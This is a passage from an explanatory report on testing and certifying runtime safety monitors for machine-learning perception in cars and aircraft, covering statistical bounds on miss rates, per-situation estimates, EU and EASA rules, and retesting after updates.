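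Engineers can avoid this mistake by testing the monitor on errors that the model actually makes, in the proportions in which they occur. They can also try to make the monitor and the model fail for different reasons. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by a group that included engineers from Airbus, Renault and Thales, suggests using different training data, types of model, sensors or hardware. But it says that estimating how far such differences prevent shared failures is a challenge.

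### How many hazards a test needs

If a monitor misses a share p of hazards, the probability that it misses none of n independent hazards is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the miss rate after a test with no misses:

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a monitor catches all 30 hazards in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is still about 10%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 hazards without a miss, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the monitor misses one of n hazards, the bound rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

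Reporting coverage by condition would expose the problem with fog, but it requires testing on many more hazards. Showing 99% coverage in each of 20 conditions takes at least 6,000 hazards, and 6,000 is enough only if the monitor misses none of them. Even a monitor with 99.9% coverage would have only a 0.25% chance of doing that, so a practical test would have to allow a few misses and use more hazards.

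The hazards also have to be independent, and consecutive video frames aren't. Suppose 300 errors come from ten foggy drives, 30 from each, and the correlation between the monitor's results within a drive is 0.5. Under a standard approximation, the 300 errors are equivalent to about 300/(1 + 29 × 0.5) ≈ 19 independent ones. The bound on the miss rate is then about 15%, compared with 1% if we assumed all 300 errors were independent.

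Safety targets are often set per hour of operation, so engineers also have to convert a failure rate per input into a rate per hour. Delseny and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that fails on one obstacle in 1,000. In a city, where it meets one obstacle a minute, it fails 0.06 times an hour. In the countryside, where it meets one an hour, it fails 0.001 times an hour, so the same test result represents a 60-fold difference in risk between the two settings.

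### A certificate for one failure in a billion

Suppose a developer wants to show a failure rate below one in a billion, as in aviation's target, with 99% confidence. If each trial has an independent chance of failure, this takes

n ≈ ln(100)/10⁻⁹ ≈ 4.6 billion trials

without a single failure. Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average can differ from the true average, requires far more:

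n = ln(100)/(2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ trials

The second number is larger because the inequality does not account for how little the average of very rare events varies. A computer running a million trials a second would need 77 minutes for the first test and about 73,000 years for the second.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certificate based on Hoeffding's inequality. A public authority would set the acceptable failure probability and the range of input changes the model must tolerate, and the developer would test the model against both. They write that a developer can use the inequality to calculate the sample size needed to certify a failure probability of one in a billion at 99% confidence. They don't give the number, which is so large that this part of the plan is impossible in practice.

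One method estimates the probability of failure without relying only on counting failures. It makes many altered versions of an image, records the model's highest confidence in a wrong answer for each, and fits a normal curve to those values. The area under the curve beyond a chosen threshold is the estimated failure probability for that image. The method then averages this probability over many images and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error in the average.

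Fitting a curve to a modest number of samples can estimate the probability of a rare failure, but the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the average, and a thousand samples will rarely include a value beyond four. The method tests whether the samples look normally distributed, but this gives very little evidence about the curve so far out. In one comparison with exact results for typing errors, the estimates were wrong by up to 0.17 percentage points, which is accurate enough for many purposes but is 1.7 million times the one-in-a-billion target.

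Levy and Perl apply the method to an emergency-braking camera but report no measurements. They also set the failure limit per hour but compare it with a failure probability per altered image. If one pedestrian appeared each minute, a failure probability of one in a billion per image would give an hourly failure rate 60 times the limit.

The certificate covers only input changes within the agreed range, so Levy and Perl still expect a monitor to detect when conditions go beyond that range and trigger a fallback. They do not say how to measure that monitor's reliability. The proposal's stronger point is that it would require an authority to state publicly how much risk is acceptable. According to their review, no major AI framework does so now.

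### What the law and standards ask for

The table separates binding law from proposals and guidance as of December 2026.

| Document | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, but with postponed duties for high-risk systems | Robustness, data collection after sale, reports of serious incidents |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Detailed specifications for AI in aviation |
| Aviation concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | AI that assists people or works with them |
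| Aviation concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Adds AI that operates with little or no human involvement |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | Safety of AI in road vehicles, including measures during operation |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which providers can address with backup or fail-safe plans. The cybersecurity duty covers inputs designed to make a model fail. A runtime monitor with a fallback could help to meet these duties, but the article sets no minimum coverage. Levy and Perl point out that it also does not specify what form the evidence should take.

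Articles 72 and 73 require providers to collect information about a system after its sale and to report serious incidents. This "post-market monitoring" could reveal errors that a runtime monitor missed, but it is different from a runtime monitor, which must act before an accident. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) gives August 2026 as the start date for high-risk systems, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

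For aircraft and cars, the Act works mainly through the rules for those industries. In response to the Act, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Because it is only a proposal, it does not bind manufacturers. A second proposal, planned for 2026, was to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*.

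EASA also states in Issue 02 of its existing concept paper, from March 2024, that the paper is not yet definitive or detailed guidance. Proposed Issue 03, published in June 2026, covers operations in which the human user may be remote or absent. EASA accepted comments on it until 12 August.

*Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, German Aerospace Center, 2025) describes two parts of the certification guidance that bear on monitors: mandatory supervision of environmental conditions during operation, and a check that those conditions match the training data. Both would help with fog, but they would not catch an error on a clear image that resembles the training data.

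In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities could ask whether the test evidence covers normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, and how the operator will detect declining performance or changes in the data. A developer could answer both questions thoroughly and still have a monitor with poor coverage, so authorities would also need to decide what results are good enough.

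The main AI risk framework in the United States, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is voluntary. Levy and Perl found no binding federal AI legislation as of early 2026. Ordinary vehicle-safety law still applies, but NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's visibility monitor under that law began only after crashes.

### Separate estimates for separate situations

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a way to keep rare conditions from disappearing into an average. Engineers divide the operational design domain into situations, such as "rain at night", and keep a separate estimate for each. If a component has succeeded r times and failed s times in a situation, then in the version they tested:

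estimated success rate = (r + 1)/(r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

The extra numbers act as one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a situation with no data starts at 50% with an uncertainty of 1. The method's overall estimate weights each situation by how often it occurs.

Herd and colleagues tested this on a modern object detector, using 10,000 road images. The table gives some of the results for detecting people.

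| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All combined | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.08 |

The combined figure barely reflects the poor result in fog because only 22 of the 24,650 people appeared in fog at dawn or dusk. Under the method's assumptions, the detection rate in those conditions is probably between 10% and 44%. Herd and colleagues cite this as an example of performance that seems adequate but needs more testing. That is too generous, since even the top of the range is well below 65%. The range could be wider if many of the 22 people were in the same few images.

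The experiment tested an object detector, but the method would also suit monitors. Engineers would count the model's errors in each situation and record how many the monitor caught. They could then adapt the result to a new place without repeating the whole test. In the example at the start of this section, a region with fog 3% of the time would have about 2,710 undetected errors per million inputs instead of 910, provided its fog was similar.

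The method needs much more data for a monitor than for a detector. A detector can be tested on every visible person, but a monitor's coverage can be measured only when the model makes an error, which in the example happens once in 1,000 inputs in clear weather. The number of situations also grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features with three possible values each make 59,049 situations, and 300 hazards in each would total about 18 million. Herd and colleagues suggest organising situations into a hierarchy, which reduces the data needed but could again hide a dangerous combination.

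Another difficulty is that the system has to know which situation it is in. When it is unsure, CUBICS splits each result among the possible situations according to their probabilities. If rain is 80% likely, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. This is sensible if the probabilities are right, but a small labelling error can badly distort the estimate for a rare situation. If 1% of the clear-daytime results were labelled as fog at dawn or dusk, the estimated detection rate in fog would rise from 25% to about 51%.

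Herd and colleagues tested this kind of mislabelling and acknowledge that small amounts visibly affect rare situations. They also report that uncertainty increases as more results are mislabelled, but their formula implies the opposite. In the 1% case, the uncertainty would fall from 0.08 to 0.03, so the estimate would seem more reliable as it became less accurate. Engineers would need to check the labels for rare conditions by hand.

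### Finding the errors a monitor missed

Companies often store large numbers of camera frames for later labelling and retraining. In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues suggest also keeping the inputs that a monitor flags, to retrain the model and build future test sets. These inputs are useful for improving the model, but they are a poor test of the same monitor. Every model error among them is one that the monitor flagged, so its measured coverage would always be 100%.

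Engineers therefore need to label some inputs that the monitor accepted. In the fog example, ignoring false alarms, 1,000 randomly chosen accepted inputs would contain about one missed error, while 1,000 accepted inputs from fog would contain about 91. Sampling heavily from conditions that a safety analysis identifies as dangerous is thus far more efficient, as long as engineers weight the results by how often each condition occurs. They should still label some randomly chosen inputs, because nobody can list every dangerous condition in advance.

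Labelling the data takes the most work. Some hazards are too rare or dangerous to collect on the road, so engineers have to simulate them or add faults to real recordings. But a simulator can omit the details that cause failures. Simulated hazards are therefore best for finding weaknesses, and estimating how often a monitor fails in service requires at least some real hazards.

Engineers can collect much of this evidence by first running the monitor in shadow mode, where it runs during normal operation but does not affect the vehicle. They can then count its false alarms and missed errors without causing unnecessary stops. Shadow mode doesn't show whether the fallback would have worked or how drivers would have reacted to the alarms.

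### Results that can be compared

The survey also calls for a common set of tests and measures for different kinds of autonomous system, because researchers now choose their own. The safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost defined earlier would be a good basis. For each condition, researchers could report these at a threshold fixed in advance, along with the number of independent hazards and the warning time.

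Tests also need to include the whole vehicle. The survey cites a comparison in which tests on recorded data gave more optimistic results than tests in a simulator, which revealed several safety violations that the recorded data had not.

Such tests are more expensive because each application needs its own simulator and an agreed measure of harm. A shared benchmark also becomes less informative if designers tune their monitors to it. Keeping some hazards secret would reduce that problem, but someone would have to maintain the secret set and occasionally replace it.

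### Repeating the tests after an update

CUBICS as published would be slow to reveal a change in coverage after engineers retrain the model, because it gives old and new evidence equal weight. Suppose a monitor caught 990 of 1,000 errors in fog before an update and only 50 of 100 afterwards. The combined figure would still be about 95%. Herd and colleagues recognise this limitation and propose giving old results less weight. Restarting the count after each major update would be safer, but the estimates would be very uncertain at first.

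When a new model replaces the old one, engineers can reuse stored recordings if the labels describe what was in the scene. They can run the new model on those recordings, find its errors and check which ones the monitor catches. A stored list of the old model's errors is less useful, because the new model's errors may differ. If the model controls the vehicle, engineers also need new simulations, because different driving decisions lead to different images.

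Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after any material update. They argue that this would be quick because the test is automated, and that a developer whose model fails could retrain it and try again. But repeated attempts weaken the certificate because each one gives an unsafe model another chance to pass. If each unsafe version has a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 10%. A regulator could require fresh test data and a stricter standard after each failure, but honest developers would also have to do more testing.

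### When the monitor itself fails

Delseny and colleagues warned in 2021 that monitors for unfamiliar inputs and unusual activations were not guaranteed to be reliable. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, argues that designers must specify what happens when a monitor fails. Without such a specification, the system might take the absence of alarms from a crashed monitor as a sign that it is operating safely.

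A common safeguard is to require a regular signal from the monitor and start the fallback if the signal stops. Engineers can test this by shutting down the monitor, freezing its camera feed or delaying its output. However, a monitor that accepts every input could still send the signal. To catch this fault, the system could occasionally give the monitor a stored image that should trigger an alarm, without letting the test alarm stop the vehicle. This tests the software but not the camera, so a dirty lens would need a separate check.

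These safeguards add their own false alarms. The right response to a failed monitor also depends on the system. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that an immediate stop can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. A car on a motorway might slow down and leave at the next exit, while an aircraft close to landing might have to abandon the approach. Engineers have to test that response too, including when the model and the monitor fail together.
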